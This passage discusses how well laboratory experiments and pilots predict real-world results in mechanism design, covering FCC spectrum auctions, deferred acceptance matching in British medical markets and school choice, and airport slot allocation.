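Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argued that people's behaviour depends on moral considerations, who is watching, the context, who chose to take part and how much is at stake, all of which can differ between the laboratory and ordinary life. In their model, a person weighs money against the discomfort of doing something that seems wrong. Being watched increases the discomfort, while higher stakes usually make the money count for more.

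In an experiment described on the economics website VoxEU, sports card dealers seemed altruistic in the laboratory but less so in their own market. Some months after an independent company started grading cards, dealers in that market began giving buyers better cards for higher offers. The change was greatest among local dealers, who had the most to gain from a good reputation.

Pilots share several of these features. The participants are volunteers, know the organisers are watching, and usually have little to gain by cheating. Levitt and List's argument is therefore a reason to expect better behaviour in a pilot than in full use. The moral part of their argument applies more strongly to a public vote on how a chatbot should treat people than to a bet on printer sales, where hardly anyone feels a moral pull. A footnote in their paper may matter more for mechanisms than the main argument.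 It says that outside the laboratory, sophisticated people look for ways to exploit others' predictable mistakes, sometimes by designing the institutions themselves. Laboratory experiments and most pilots leave these people out.

The economist Colin Camerer replied in 2010 that the differences matter less than Levitt and List suggest, and that researchers can change an experiment to resemble the setting they care about. He saw no evidence that experiments designed in this way fail to carry over. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) explain in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* that he also distinguished experiments meant to guide a policy, which have to carry over to the place where the policy will apply, from those meant to uncover general principles, which don't have to match any particular place. Anyone promoting a mechanism on the strength of a pilot is using the pilot to guide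 a policy, so they would need to show that it resembled the intended use in the respects that matter.

Kessler and Vesterlund think much of the argument is about the wrong question. Few experimenters expect the size of an effect to carry over, and both sides largely agree that its direction often does. The size carries over only if the cause has a linear effect that doesn't depend on other conditions, but the direction carries over as long as more of the cause never produces less of the effect and no other change in conditions reverses that relationship. In their example, adding bidders to an auction should increase the number who fall for the winner's curse, whether the bidders are students or oil executives, though probably not by the same amount.

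This is a sensible way to read most pilots. If a pilot finds that people cast more votes on subjects they care about and that satisfaction rose by 12%, the first finding will probably hold elsewhere, but the 12% figure probably won't. This reading assumes that nothing else reverses the relationship, which is hard to guarantee for a mechanism. In the vote on the park, the decision reversed when 7% of people spent their credits differently.

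Al-Ubaydli and List, responding to Camerer in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, concluded that nobody could settle whether laboratory results generalise to the field until researchers had run more field experiments that connect the laboratory to the settings of interest. In his 2026 paper, List complains that economists are now too quick to dismiss laboratory experiments. He argues that laboratory and field experiments measure different things, and that researchers need both. A pilot can show what a community did, but organisers may have to test the same rules in a laboratory to find out why.

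*Dimensions of Parallelism* (Plott, 1986) describes a flying club that was choosing which aircraft to buy. One member had secretly designed the order of votes so that the club would pick the aircraft he preferred. The club did pick it, but that alone could not prove that the voting order was responsible. Researchers then gave volunteers cash incentives that matched the preferences club members had reported, and found that changing the order changed the result. Applying this finding to the club means assuming that its members' real preferences were similar to those given to the volunteers, and that they voted as the volunteers did. Further experiments can test other sets of preferences, but the second assumption remains partly a matter of judgement.

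Plott also proposed a more modest use for experiments, which doesn't require claiming that the laboratory resembles the world. Railway companies wanted the American government to make barge operators publicly file any rate changes in advance, arguing that this would increase competition and protect small operators. Hong and Plott, in *Rate Filing Policies for Inland Water Transportation*, built laboratory markets with the main economic features of the barge trade and required 15 days' notice of new rates. Prices rose, less cargo moved, and the small operators did worse.

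This shifted the burden of proof to the railways, though it didn't prove that the rule would harm the real barge trade. The railways had relied on a general theory that publishing prices helps competition, and they now had to explain why it should hold on the Mississippi when it had failed in a much simpler market. Plott advised experimenters to copy the industry closely, because every difference gives the other side a possible excuse to dismiss the result.

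Whether a pilot succeeds or fails, the side that expected otherwise has to explain why full use would be different. If futarchy chooses grants badly in a friendly community of three hundred people, its supporters have to explain why it would do better in a ministry with lobbyists. If it chooses well, people who said it could never work can point to a difference that matters, such as the lack of anyone with $10 million to gain from the result. The supporters then need to run a trial that includes such a person.

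## Spectrum auctions: what laboratory tests found and missed

In the American auctions of radio spectrum, telephone companies bid hundreds of millions of dollars from the start, under rules that economists had first tested on students bidding for small sums. The economists also recorded what they had tested and why, so this is the best-documented case of a mechanism going from the laboratory to full use.

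For decades, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held hearings to decide which applicant for a licence would best serve the public. In the 1980s it switched to lotteries. *Auctioning off the FCC's Crown Jewels* (Nadin, 2008) describes how people hoping to win a licence and resell it applied under several names to improve their chances. Computer scientists now call this tactic a Sybil attack. In 1993, Congress allowed the FCC to hold auctions instead.

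Some earlier auctions in other countries had gone badly. In *Progress in Economics*, the philosophers Alexandrova and Northcott describe a sale in New Zealand in which the winner paid the second-highest bid and there was no minimum price. A student bid $5 for a small-town television licence and paid nothing, because nobody else had bid. In Australia, an unknown company outbid Rupert Murdoch and then failed to pay, and the rules set no penalty for this.

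### Licences that are worth more together

The FCC chose a simultaneous ascending auction, in which all the licences are open for bidding at once, in rounds. After each round, everyone sees the highest bid on each licence, and anyone can raise it by at least a set amount in the next round. The auction ends only when a round passes without a new bid on any licence. An activity rule discourages companies from waiting to see what others do. A company that bids on fewer licences in one round loses the right to bid on as many later.

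This format helps companies that want several neighbouring licences, because they can watch all the prices together. If the FCC sold the licences one at a time, they would have to guess the later prices. But companies can still end up with only part of what they need, which economists call the exposure problem. Suppose the FCC is selling two licences, North and South, which three companies value as follows (in millions of dollars):

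| Company | North only | South only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Northern | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Southern | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The national company would make the best use of the licences, since they are worth $14 million to it and only $12 million to the other two combined. It can win both by paying just over $6 million for each. But it doesn't know how much its rivals will pay. If the southern company is willing to pay $9 million, the national company may have the top bid on North at $6 million when the price of South passes $8 million. If it keeps bidding until it wins South, it will pay $15 million for licences worth $14 million. If it stops, it will have paid $6 million for a licence worth $4 million to it. A cautious company would stop at $4 million on each licence and win neither, even when it should have won both.

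Package bidding solves this by letting the national company offer one price for the pair, so that it gets both or neither. But it creates a threshold problem for small bidders. Suppose the southern company values South at $9 million, so the small companies' combined value is $15 million and they should win. The national company has bid $12 million for the pair, and the small companies have bid $5 million each. To win, they need to add more than $2 million between them. Each would prefer the other to pay it, but if both wait, the national company wins.

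Packages also make the auction harder to run. With k licences there are 2^k − 1 possible packages, or 4,095 for twelve licences and 262,143 for eighteen. Finding the combination of bids that raises the most money can take a computer impractically long, and a losing bidder may have no way to check the result.

### What the experimenters did in 1993 and 1994

The economist Charles Plott worked on the first auctions from autumn 1993 to autumn 1994, at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott, 1997) reviews how the FCC used experiments to help write the rules, develop the software and manage the sale. A testbed is a small working version of a mechanism, with participants who earn money for doing well in it. *The Continuous Combinatorial Auction Architecture* (Plott, Lee and Maron, 2013) lists three questions that a testbed should answer: whether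 the mechanism does what it should, whether it does so for reasons the designers understand and can expect to hold at a larger scale, and whether it will work in the intended setting.

The early experiments showed that people could use a computerised auction of many items, which was far from obvious in 1993. They also revealed behaviour that theory had not predicted. In one format, the price rose continuously and bidders dropped out until only one was left. Some stayed in just to make a rival pay more, at the risk of winning something they didn't want. Bidders did this less when they couldn't see who was still in, but Plott warned that bidders in the same room might work that out from the click of a key.

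Each rule's effect also depended on the other rules and on the software, so Plott's team tested the whole system in three stages. First, students with assigned values for the licences bid against each other on the FCC's software. Then the team paid the same students to look for ways to derail the auction, such as withdrawing a bid and starting again, and to keep diaries of what they tried. Finally, a second program recalculated the results to check the FCC's arithmetic.

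Shortly before the first sale, Plott found that the bidding software was flawed. According to Nadin, Plott and an undergraduate, Antonio Rangel, built a manual backup system. Plott also sat on a committee that advised the FCC during the sale in July 1994. The experiments had shown that the time between rounds made little difference to the result, so the committee knew it could safely speed up the auction.

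The experimenters had much less influence over the basic form of the auction. By the time of the later tests, the FCC had decided to make bids public and to rule out package bids, so Plott's team could only make that format work as well as possible. Other economists at Caltech had been developing package auctions, and some were already worried that the FCC's format would hurt companies that needed combinations of licences.

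The first auctions ran smoothly. Seven sales between 1994 and 1996 raised $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected. It is harder to tell whether the licences went to the companies that could make the best use of them, because companies keep their valuations secret. Similar licences sold for similar prices and few were resold, which both suggest that they did. The philosopher Francesco Guala describes a further check, in which researchers copied a real auction as closely as they could in the laboratory. Prices in the two followed similar paths, and the laboratory prices were known to be efficient. This evidence is useful but indirect, because the researchers had to guess how much the licences were worth to the companies, and different values might have produced a similar path.

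### Signals in the last three digits

Some bidders in spectrum auctions used the last three digits of their bids to send messages, since those digits made no financial difference to a company bidding tens of millions of dollars. For example, a company might bid $41,000,378 to warn a rival that it would retaliate in market number 378 if the rival didn't back off. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk (2001), in *Collusion via Signaling in Multiple Object Auctions with Complementarities*, report that the FCC fined Mercury PCS $650,000 in 1997 for ending its bids with such numbers.

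Their paper gives an example of how much sellers can lose. One bidder values item A at 96 and item B at 72, and the other values them at 6 and 54. If they compete, the first bidder wins both and pays 60 in total. If each bids only on its favourite, each pays the minimum of 1. The seller gets 2 instead of 60, and item B goes to the bidder who values it less.

Kwasnica and Sherstyuk tested whether bidders would collude without communicating. Volunteers stayed in the same group of two or five for up to 25 auctions. Pairs often colluded, especially if they had already taken part in the same kind of experiment, but groups of five showed no sign of it. A trial with newcomers and plenty of competition could therefore easily miss collusion. In real spectrum auctions, the same companies meet repeatedly, and only two may still be competing for a particular licence by the later rounds.

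Some laboratory research did find signalling. In *FCC Auction Design*, Giberson summarises an assessment by the experimental economists Vernon Smith and David Porter of the first 12 years of auctions. They wrote that various signalling games had surprised the FCC, but that researchers had seen the same behaviour many times in experiments. They complained that the FCC then responded with new rules it had not tested.

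Publishing bidders' identities made collusion easier. The original designers thought that companies were unsure how much the licences were worth and would bid more confidently if they could see what well-informed rivals were doing. Banks, Olson and colleagues argue in *Theory, Experiment and the Federal Communications Commission Spectrum Auctions* that this assumption was never well supported, and that publishing names helped companies recognise and punish each other. The FCC later restricted bids to preset amounts, so bidders could no longer use spare digits to signal to each other, but suspicion of collusion continued. In 2008 it hid bidders' names until the auction ended.

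Small stakes can also remove the opportunity to misbehave. A student bidding 30 points for a licence has no spare digits in which to encode a message to other bidders. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's volunteers signalled by choosing which item to bid on first, so the experiment revealed that bidders signal to each other, but not that they could do so through the digits of their bids.

### Package bidding in the laboratory

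Congress ordered an independent evaluation of the FCC's auction format, including experiments on alternatives. Banks and colleagues compared the FCC's format with a package auction that the consulting firm Charles River Associates had designed for the agency. When licences were worth more together than separately, the package auction allocated them better, but it took much longer and was unreliable in extreme cases. The experiments also found that several of the FCC's rules made the allocation worse, and that designers had to trade efficiency against speed.

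In August 2000, the FCC was preparing to use package bidding for a sale of the 700 MHz band. Cybernomics' *Plans and Procedures for the Experimental Testing of the FCC Package Bidding* describes a test in which paid bidders competed for profit and earned a bounty for each software error they found. A second program, using different mathematical software, was to recalculate the winners after every round. In one test that month, a defect stopped the organisers from changing the minimum bid increase mid-auction. The FCC also hired high-school students, who, according to RCR Wireless' *High-school students test auction software*, earned $15 an hour, $25 for winning a licence below budget and a further reward for finding bugs, and lost $15 for going over budget. Hiring students was a reasonable way to find software errors, but their bids were little evidence of how companies would bid, since they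 had more reason to stay within a budget than to maximise profit.

Data from some of these software tests are public in the FCC's *Auction Test Data*. Cybernomics' experiments comparing package bidding with the existing format were more important than the software tests for anyone deciding which format to use, but later researchers could not recover the data, so nobody can reanalyse the results.

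In 2004, the FCC asked the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt to test a package auction it had already built. Student participants found bugs in the software, according to Caltech, and Goeree concluded that the design was too complicated and performed poorly. He and Holt developed a simpler design called hierarchical package bidding, in which the FCC defines the packages in advance so that they nest like counties within states. To find the winners, it compares the best package bid for each region with the total of the bids on single licenses there, then compares the best national bid with the total for the regions. A bidder could check this calculation with pencil and paper.

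Goeree, Holt and Ledyard tested package bidding with 18 licences and seven bidders in *An Experimental Comparison of Flexible and Tiered Package Bidding* (2007). Six were regional bidders who could win up to four licences each. The seventh was a national bidder who could win twelve, which together were worth 3.2 times the sum of their separate values to that bidder. The bidders were students who had taken part in similar experiments, and they earned an average of $36 in an hour and a half.

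Students bid under four conditions. In one they could bid only on single licences, and in another they could bid on any package they liked. The other two had different sets of preset packages, each of which suited only half of the regional bidders. Each condition had five sessions of six auctions for cash. Efficiency is the total value of the licences to their winners, as a share of the highest possible total. The table shows revenue as a share of that maximum.

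| Format | Efficiency | Revenue | Licences unsold, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single licences only | 85.1% | 65.6% | 2.1 |
| Any package | 89.7% | 70.8% | 1.0 |
| Preset packages (two versions) | 92.9% and 94.0% | 77.9% and 76.5% | Almost none |

The exposure problem was easy to see in four of the auctions. The best allocation gave the national bidder 12, 12, 12 and 11 licences, but without package bids it won 7, 2, 5 and 1.

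Goeree and colleagues had expected full flexibility to do best, but regional bidders who made up their own packages often chose overlapping ones, which could not be combined to beat the national bidder. In rounds when the national bidder was winning nothing, the regional bidders held all twelve contested licences only 10% of the time. With preset packages, they held eleven or twelve more than 95% of the time.

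The 120 auctions provide only five independent observations per condition, because the same people took part in all six auctions of a session. Bidding on any package raised more revenue than single bids in all five comparisons, and Goeree and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04. But if the two formats tended to raise the same revenue, one or the other would come out ahead in all five comparisons by chance one time in 16, which is a p-value of 0.06. Their comparison of preset with flexible packages has ten observations because it uses each of the five flexible sessions twice. Still, preset packages raised more revenue in all ten, so they probably do raise more in auctions like these.

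Work on the designs also exposed smaller faults. In one version, the software discarded losing bids after each round. Suppose a package bid of 30 on licences A, B and C is winning, and someone has bid 12 on B. A new bid of 12 on A should bring the small bidders' total to 24, and a bid of 9 on C would then beat the package. But if the software has discarded the bid on B, someone has to make it again, and by then the software has discarded the bid on A. This can repeat without the small bidders ever beating the package. The solution was to keep all losing bids.

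Another fault was in how the software divided the price of a winning package among its licences, which determines how much a small bidder must offer to compete. If the software ignores the size of each licence, an aggressive package bid can make the small ones far too expensive and drive their bidders out. The 2007 experiment treated all licences as the same size, so it could not have revealed this fault, however many sessions the researchers ran.

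Goeree and colleagues assumed that the FCC could choose packages that suited at least some bidders, and that at least one bidder would want the national package. If either assumption failed, they expected the advantage to shrink or disappear.

### The live auctions of 2003 and 2008

The FCC first used package bidding in a live auction in 2003, in a small sale that drew a single bid. The sale showed that the FCC could run such an auction, but with one bid there was no competition to reveal an exposure or threshold problem.

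The second trial, the FCC's 2008 sale of the 700 MHz band, was far larger. The band is valuable because its signals travel a long way and pass through walls. For one part of it, the C block, companies could bid on twelve regional licences or on three preset packages, the largest of which covered all 50 states with eight licences. Goeree and Holt (2008) write in *Hierarchical package bidding* that the FCC based this decision on their "wind tunnel" tests. The 2007 experiment had three levels of bidding, but the FCC used only two. The published research included a fifth condition with two levels, also with five sessions, and Goeree said that this still did better than the old format.

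The whole auction raised a record $19.12 billion, but there are several reasons not to treat this as confirmation of the laboratory result.

Package bidding applied only to the C block, which brought in about a quarter of the money, and companies placed few package bids. The University of Virginia, where Holt worked, reported that the bid for the national package reached $4.71 billion on 31 January and that bids on the package's eight regional licences overtook it on 4 February, at a combined $4.73 billion. The package never regained the lead.

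The early bids on the package may not have been serious attempts to win it. Google had offered to bid at least $4.6 billion if the FCC made the winner open its network to any phone and any software. The final rules imposed this requirement on any winner if bids on the block reached $4.6 billion. Bidding on the package stopped soon after the price passed that mark. Nadin thinks Google probably never wanted to run a national network and was happy to stop once it had secured open access. The students in the laboratory could not have had such a motive, because they earned money only from licences they won.

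The regional bids also won in a different way than in the experiment. In the laboratory, preset packages helped several small bidders to combine against a large one. In 2008, Verizon, one of the industry's largest companies, won the C block across the continental United States and Hawaii by bidding on separate regional licences, which the exposure problem should have made risky. Perhaps Verizon could afford the risk, or its existing network made each region valuable even without the others. Either way, the auction did not really test whether small bidders could overcome the threshold problem.

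Even a sale with dozens of package bids would have been only one observation, and the FCC had started hiding bidders' names at the same time. High revenue also does not prove that the licences went to the companies that valued them most.

### What the experiments justified

Many people credited game theory with the success of the 1994 auctions. The economists John McMillan and Preston McAfee, who helped design them, wrote that the FCC chose a new format because theorists had predicted it would increase competition and match licences to companies better. Alexandrova and Northcott argue that theory could not have justified the design without experiments.

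Theory often identified opposing effects without showing which was larger. Public bids, for example, should raise revenue by making companies less afraid of the winner's curse, but they also make collusion easier, which lowers revenue. Whether to allow package bids depended on how much more the licences were worth together, which nobody knew. No model covered the whole auction, and the available models assumed perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets, usually competing for a single item.

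Alexandrova and Northcott therefore treat a model as an "open formula", a causal claim with its conditions left blank. For example, the claim might be that open auctions prevent the winner's curse under conditions nobody has yet specified. Experimenters supply those conditions by building a particular combination of rules, software and surroundings in which the claim is true. They then have good evidence about that combination, but must test again if they change it significantly. This matches Plott's experience that rules affected one another in ways nobody could predict. Morett (2019), in *How To Build An Auction Machine*, similarly gives some of the credit to experimenters' practical knowledge.

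*Building economic machines* (Guala, 2001) also examines how theory and experiments contributed to the FCC's auction design. On his account, the experiments tested a specific system, much as engineers test a prototype. *From the Laboratory to the Outside World* (Guala, 2009) describes mechanism design as the most favourable case for applying laboratory results elsewhere. The FCC could make its auction resemble the experiment by requiring every bidder to use the rules and software that the students had tested, whereas most researchers have to argue that their experiment resembles the world.

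This argument is strong for rules and software, but designers can't choose the bidders or control what they want. Bidders' use of trailing digits and Google's interest in open access both came from the bidders themselves, whom the FCC could not copy from the laboratory.

Some critics think that both theory and experiments get too much credit, because bidders' interests shaped the rules. There is good evidence that companies tried to influence them. McMillan worked for the FCC, but McAfee worked for a prospective bidder, Airtouch, and Plott recalls companies promoting rules out of self-interest and fear. Before a 2006 auction, the FCC proposed to keep bid information secret, with the support of the Department of Justice, but then agreed to reveal everything if certain easily met conditions were satisfied. *Experience of Peter Cramton Advising Bidders in Spectrum Auctions* says that Cramton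 developed an information rule for T-Mobile for that auction, that the FCC adopted it, and that T-Mobile paid substantially less for its spectrum than Verizon did.

Lobbying could well explain why the FCC published bids and banned bids on packages of licenses in 1994, since theory did not settle either question. It is a poor explanation of why the auction ran smoothly, because the software had to add up the bids correctly whatever rules companies lobbied for. The months of testing were probably the main reason it ran smoothly.

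### How later auctions were tested

Several governments later adopted the combinatorial clock auction, in which companies can bid on a very large number of packages of licenses and a complicated formula determines what they pay. After it had become popular, researchers compared it with simpler formats in the laboratory, and it did worst on both efficiency and revenue.

Experiments also could not cover every possible situation. A full description of one bidder's preferences needs a separate value for every possible package of licences. In Goeree and Holt's experiments, as in several others, licences were worth more together because they were next to each other. But companies may also want many licences to spread a fixed cost, such as the cost of developing a network, which can make different combinations valuable. Researchers have since combined experiments with computer simulations, which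 can test far more sets of values than experiments with students can.

The FCC relied heavily on simulations for its incentive auction of 2016–17, which was more complicated than anything it had done before. It paid television stations to give up their channels in one half of the auction and sold the freed spectrum to mobile companies in the other. If clearing the channels proved too expensive, the FCC could try again with fewer. Stations that stayed on air might have to move to a different channel, and a computer had to find channels where they wouldn't interfere with one another.

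The designers of the half that bought channels started from theoretical analysis of simplified models. The FCC then used simulations to check whether many parts of the design would work in more realistic conditions, and outside researchers have since run their own to see how the design could have been improved. Simulations suit this problem because a few students in a room can't reproduce the interference between hundreds of real stations. But simulated bidders do only what they are programmed to do, so they can test a design only against strategies its designers have thought of, while a student paid to break the auction may find others.

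## Matching systems and airport slots

The FCC had never held the kind of sale it was designing in 1994, but economists have also tested rules meant to replace existing systems. Experiments on matching, which assigns people to jobs or school places, helped persuade Boston to change how it fills its schools. Experiments on airport slots, the rights to take off or land at a busy airport in a given hour, also supported a new system. But in 2009, after thirty years of argument, the American government dropped a plan to auction slots.

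### How deferred acceptance works

Suppose three junior doctors need jobs and three hospitals have one job each. Everyone sends a ranking to a central office, known as a clearinghouse:

| Doctor | Ranking of hospitals | Hospital | Ranking of doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City, Hill, Lake | City | Cal, Ana, Ben |
| Ben | City, Hill, Lake | Hill | Ben, Ana, Cal |
| Cal | Hill, City, Lake | Lake | Ana, Ben, Cal |

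Under deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, each doctor applies to her favourite hospital. The hospital holds on to its best applicant and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. A hospital can drop the doctor it is holding if a better one applies, so no job is final until the applications stop. A computer works through the steps:

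1. Ana and Ben apply to City, and Cal applies to Hill. City holds Ana and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to Hill, which prefers him to Cal and rejects Cal.
3. Cal applies to City, which prefers Cal to Ana and rejects Ana.
4. Ana applies to Hill, which prefers Ben and rejects her.
5. Ana applies to Lake, which accepts her.

Cal goes to City, Ben to Hill and Ana to Lake. This result is stable, meaning no doctor and hospital prefer each other to their current matches. Ana would rather be at City or Hill, but both prefer the doctor they got. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable match, because any hospital a doctor likes better than her own has already rejected her for someone it prefers, and hospitals only replace a doctor with one they like better.

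The rule is also strategy-proof for the doctors, which means no doctor can get a better job by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit. Ben loses nothing by trying City first, because Hill will still take him afterwards. Hospitals can sometimes gain from a false ranking when the doctors are the ones applying.

A stable matching can leave people with jobs they would rather trade. Ben and Cal would both be happier if they swapped jobs, but City would then have Ben, though it prefers Ana, and Ana would have good reason to complain.

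### Why some British medical matches failed

By the late 1960s, British hospitals were competing so fiercely for medical students that they hired some a year and a half before graduation, which economists call unravelling. Many regions set up clearinghouses on the advice of a Royal Commission, but nobody knew that the choice of matching rule mattered, so the regions invented their own.

Newcastle multiplied the doctor's ranking of the hospital by the hospital's ranking of the doctor and filled the jobs with the lowest products first, breaking ties in the doctor's favour. In the example, Ana and City, Ben and Hill, and Cal and City each have a product of 2. The tie-break puts Ana at City, Ben goes to Hill, and Cal is left with Lake. But Cal prefers City to Lake, and City prefers Cal to Ana. If Cal and City expect this result, they can agree on the job in advance and list only each other, which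 gives them a product of 1.

People in Newcastle did much the same. By the time the region abandoned its scheme in 1981, 80% of the rankings named only one choice, and that choice was mutual. Birmingham's similar rule also failed. Edinburgh replaced a rule of this type with a stable one in 1969, and Cardiff adopted a stable one around 1971. Both stable rules were still in use about thirty years later.

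This history suggested that stability was important, but the regions also differed in size, local customs and ties to neighbouring areas. Some unstable rules had survived, and a few stable ones elsewhere had failed. To isolate the effect of the rule, Kagel and Roth built small job markets in a laboratory for *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*.

Each session had six "firms" and six "workers", half of them high-productivity and half low-productivity. Participants earned about $15 for matching with a high-productivity partner and about $5 for matching with a low-productivity one. Each market had three periods. Matching cost each partner $2 in the first period, $1 in the second, and nothing in the third. But firms could make only one offer per period, so those who waited risked ending up unmatched.

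After ten of these markets, the researchers ran fifteen more with a clearinghouse in the last period of each. Three sessions used Newcastle's rule and three used deferred acceptance, with identical instructions. The table gives the average total cost of early matches per market.

| Rule | Last five markets before the clearinghouse | Last five markets with it |
|---|---|---|
| Newcastle | $7.34 | $6.14 |
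| Deferred acceptance | $8.14 | $1.74 |

Three sessions under each rule is a small sample. Even if the rules made no difference, all three sessions with deferred acceptance would be cheaper than all three with Newcastle's rule one time in 20. The volunteers' behaviour makes chance a less likely explanation. High-productivity participants had a good reason to keep matching early under Newcastle's rule, where 14% of them ended up with a low-productivity partner, compared with 3% under deferred acceptance.

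The result also depended on the payoffs. In five earlier sessions, a match between two high-productivity participants earned each of them $5 less, which halved the cost of a bad match. Early matching by these participants fell by about half as soon as either clearinghouse opened. After that, it did not rise significantly under Newcastle's rule or fall significantly under deferred acceptance. Kagel and Roth had seen this weaker result before they ran the sessions that reproduced the British history. They report both, and the pattern makes sense, since people will pay less to avoid a smaller loss. But the experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that the matching rule alone can cause unravelling when bad matches are costly.

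The history and the experiment are much stronger evidence together than either is alone. Differences between Newcastle and Edinburgh might explain the history, but they can't explain the results in a Pittsburgh laboratory where only the rule differed. The small payments or the choice of payoffs might explain the experimental results, but British doctors were deciding where to start their careers, and nobody chose their payoffs. A sceptic would need two separate explanations that happened to predict the same pattern. However, the experiment was not a blind prediction, because its designers already knew which rules had failed.

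The laboratory also showed how people came to use the new clearinghouse, which the historical records could not. Most people kept trying to match early, and some ended up in the clearinghouse by accident because the limit on offers kept them from matching. Under deferred acceptance they did well there, and workers learned to refuse early offers before firms learned to stop making them. From the twentieth market on, high-productivity workers refused every offer in the earliest period.

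In the first five markets with a clearinghouse, the two rules reduced early matching by about the same amount, and the difference between them appeared only later. Researchers running a pilot that stopped after those five markets would have concluded that Newcastle's rule was as good as deferred acceptance.

Laboratory experiments can also help explain rare failures. Niederle and Roth wrote that they knew of about a hundred markets organised by stable matching and only a handful that had failed. One of those was the American match for gastroenterology specialists. Its history fitted several explanations equally well, so researchers recreated the market on a small scale and varied supply and demand to see which kinds of shock would make it collapse.

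### Choosing schools in the laboratory

Many American cities used to assign school places by what economists call the Boston mechanism. It fills as many places as possible with children who listed the school first, then with those who listed it second, and so on. Each school admits children in a priority order set by law, often starting with those who live nearby.

If City, Hill and Lake were schools with the same rankings as before, City would take Ana and Hill would take Cal in the first round. Ben would be left with Lake, even though he has top priority at Hill. He could have got into Hill by pretending it was his favourite. Families knew this, and a school-assignment office in Minneapolis advised parents to list a true favourite first and then two "realistic" choices.

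*School choice* (Chen and Sönmez, 2006) compared the Boston mechanism with two strategy-proof rules, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. Top trading cycles lets students swap priorities. In the example, Ben would trade his priority at Hill for Cal's priority at City, and both would get their first choice. Ana could fairly complain that she had a better claim to City than Ben did, so top trading cycles gives up stability to make students better off overall.

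The experiment had 12 sessions, each with 36 students competing for 36 places at seven schools. In the more realistic of two settings, most students wanted the same two small schools and earned from $16 for a place at their favourite school down to $2 for their least favourite. In the other setting, their preferences were random. Each student submitted one ranking, with no practice. The table gives the share who misreported their preferences.

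| Rule | Realistic setting | Random setting |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 86% | 72% |
| Top trading cycles | 50% | 57% |
| Deferred acceptance | 28% | 44% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the Boston mechanism. Chen and Sönmez usually required a student's whole ranking to be truthful under Boston, but under the other rules they ignored the schools listed below the student's local school, whose order can't affect the result. The type of misreporting is better evidence that incentives mattered. About two-thirds of students moved their local school up the list under Boston, where this is often sensible, compared with about 11% under deferred acceptance.

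School officials had defended the Boston mechanism by pointing out how many children got their first choice, which was 75% in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the experiment, 71% of students under the Boston mechanism got the school they had listed first, but only 28.5% got the one they truly wanted most. Officials could not have found this gap in their own records, which held only the lists parents submitted. The same problem affects any pilot that judges a voting rule by how well the result matches the votes.

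### Which findings carried over

Chen and Sönmez also reported that students earned the most under deferred acceptance, which surprised them because theory favoured top trading cycles. They had only two sessions for each rule in each setting, so they simulated thousands of new groups by mixing the rankings of the 72 students in those sessions, which added no data from new students. Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn ran many more of these simulations in *A Comment On: School Choice* (2009) and found that the lead over top trading cycles was not statistically significant. Deferred acceptance still beat Boston in the realistic setting, but no rule was clearly ahead in the random one. Chen and Sönmez published their own correction, *Corrigendum to "School choice"* (2011), after finding that they had used only ten tie-breaking lotteries for part of the analysis.

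Later experiments reversed the ranking. *School choice under complete information* (Chen, Liang and Sönmez, 2016) repeated the realistic setting but told students everyone's preferences. Top trading cycles did best on both truth-telling and efficiency. *School Choice and Information* (Pais and Pintér, 2006) also found top trading cycles the most efficient, and about as good as deferred acceptance at encouraging truthful rankings. It too found more manipulation under the Boston mechanism.

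The finding that people misreport more under Boston than under deferred acceptance has therefore held up well. The size of the difference has not been stable, since the misreporting rate under deferred acceptance went from 28% to 44% within a single experiment when the preferences changed. The ranking of the two strategy-proof rules was the least reliable finding, because it depended on what students knew about each other. When a pilot finds one of two promising mechanisms slightly ahead, that ranking is likely to be unreliable too.

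People also misreport their preferences under strategy-proof rules outside the laboratory. Surveys suggest that some young doctors in the American medical match skip hospitals they would prefer, even though the rule gives them no reason to. Laboratory volunteers who make each application themselves, one step at a time, do this too. Perhaps they dislike rejection or don't believe the official advice. Proving that honesty is the best policy does not make everyone honest, so organisers would have to explain the rule well and check whether people understood it.

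Officials sometimes change the rule in ways that mean ranking honestly is no longer the best strategy. Many places that use deferred acceptance limit how many schools a family can list. If the doctors in the example could list only two hospitals, an honest Ana would list City and Hill and end up without a job. An experiment with full-length lists can't reveal this problem.

### From the laboratory to Boston

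New York City decided in October 2003 to use a version of deferred acceptance to place about 100,000 students a year in high schools, and Boston gave up its old mechanism in 2005. Calsamiglia and colleagues say Chen and Sönmez's experiment played an important part in persuading Boston's officials. They add that the choice between the two strategy-proof rules depended mainly on how officials weighed stability against efficiency, so the mistaken ranking probably did little harm.

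A theoretical critique of the Boston mechanism was an influence alongside the experiment. Economists published it in 2003, and the *Boston Globe* described it within months. Parents told the newspaper it would be a relief to write down the school they really wanted. According to class slides published by ABFER, an Asian economics research bureau, England banned a group of "first preference first" rules in 2007, and Denver, New Orleans and Washington adopted new systems between 2012 and 2014. Chicago abandoned its mechanism partway through the process in 2009.

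### Airlines around a table

In the late 1960s, planes often queued in the air above America's busiest airports. *Airport Congestion Management* (Brueckner 2009) explains that landing fees depended on a plane's weight and not on the time of day, so airlines had little reason to avoid busy hours. In 1968 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited the number of slots at four airports: LaGuardia and Kennedy in New York, O'Hare in Chicago and Washington National. At each airport, a committee of airlines divided the slots by unanimous agreement.

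Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, allowing them to compete on routes and fares. Staff at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated both, worried that the committees would keep new competitors out. They hired three economists, Grether, Isaac and Plott, who wrote *Alternative Methods of Allocating Airport Slots* (1979).

The economists expected each committee's decision to depend on what would happen if it failed to agree. Suppose two airlines have to divide ten slots and neither can pay the other. If the slots are split equally when they fail to agree, neither airline has any reason to accept fewer than five. If they instead keep last year's split of eight and two, the larger airline has no reason to accept fewer than eight. In both cases, the split doesn't depend on which airline would make better use of the slots.

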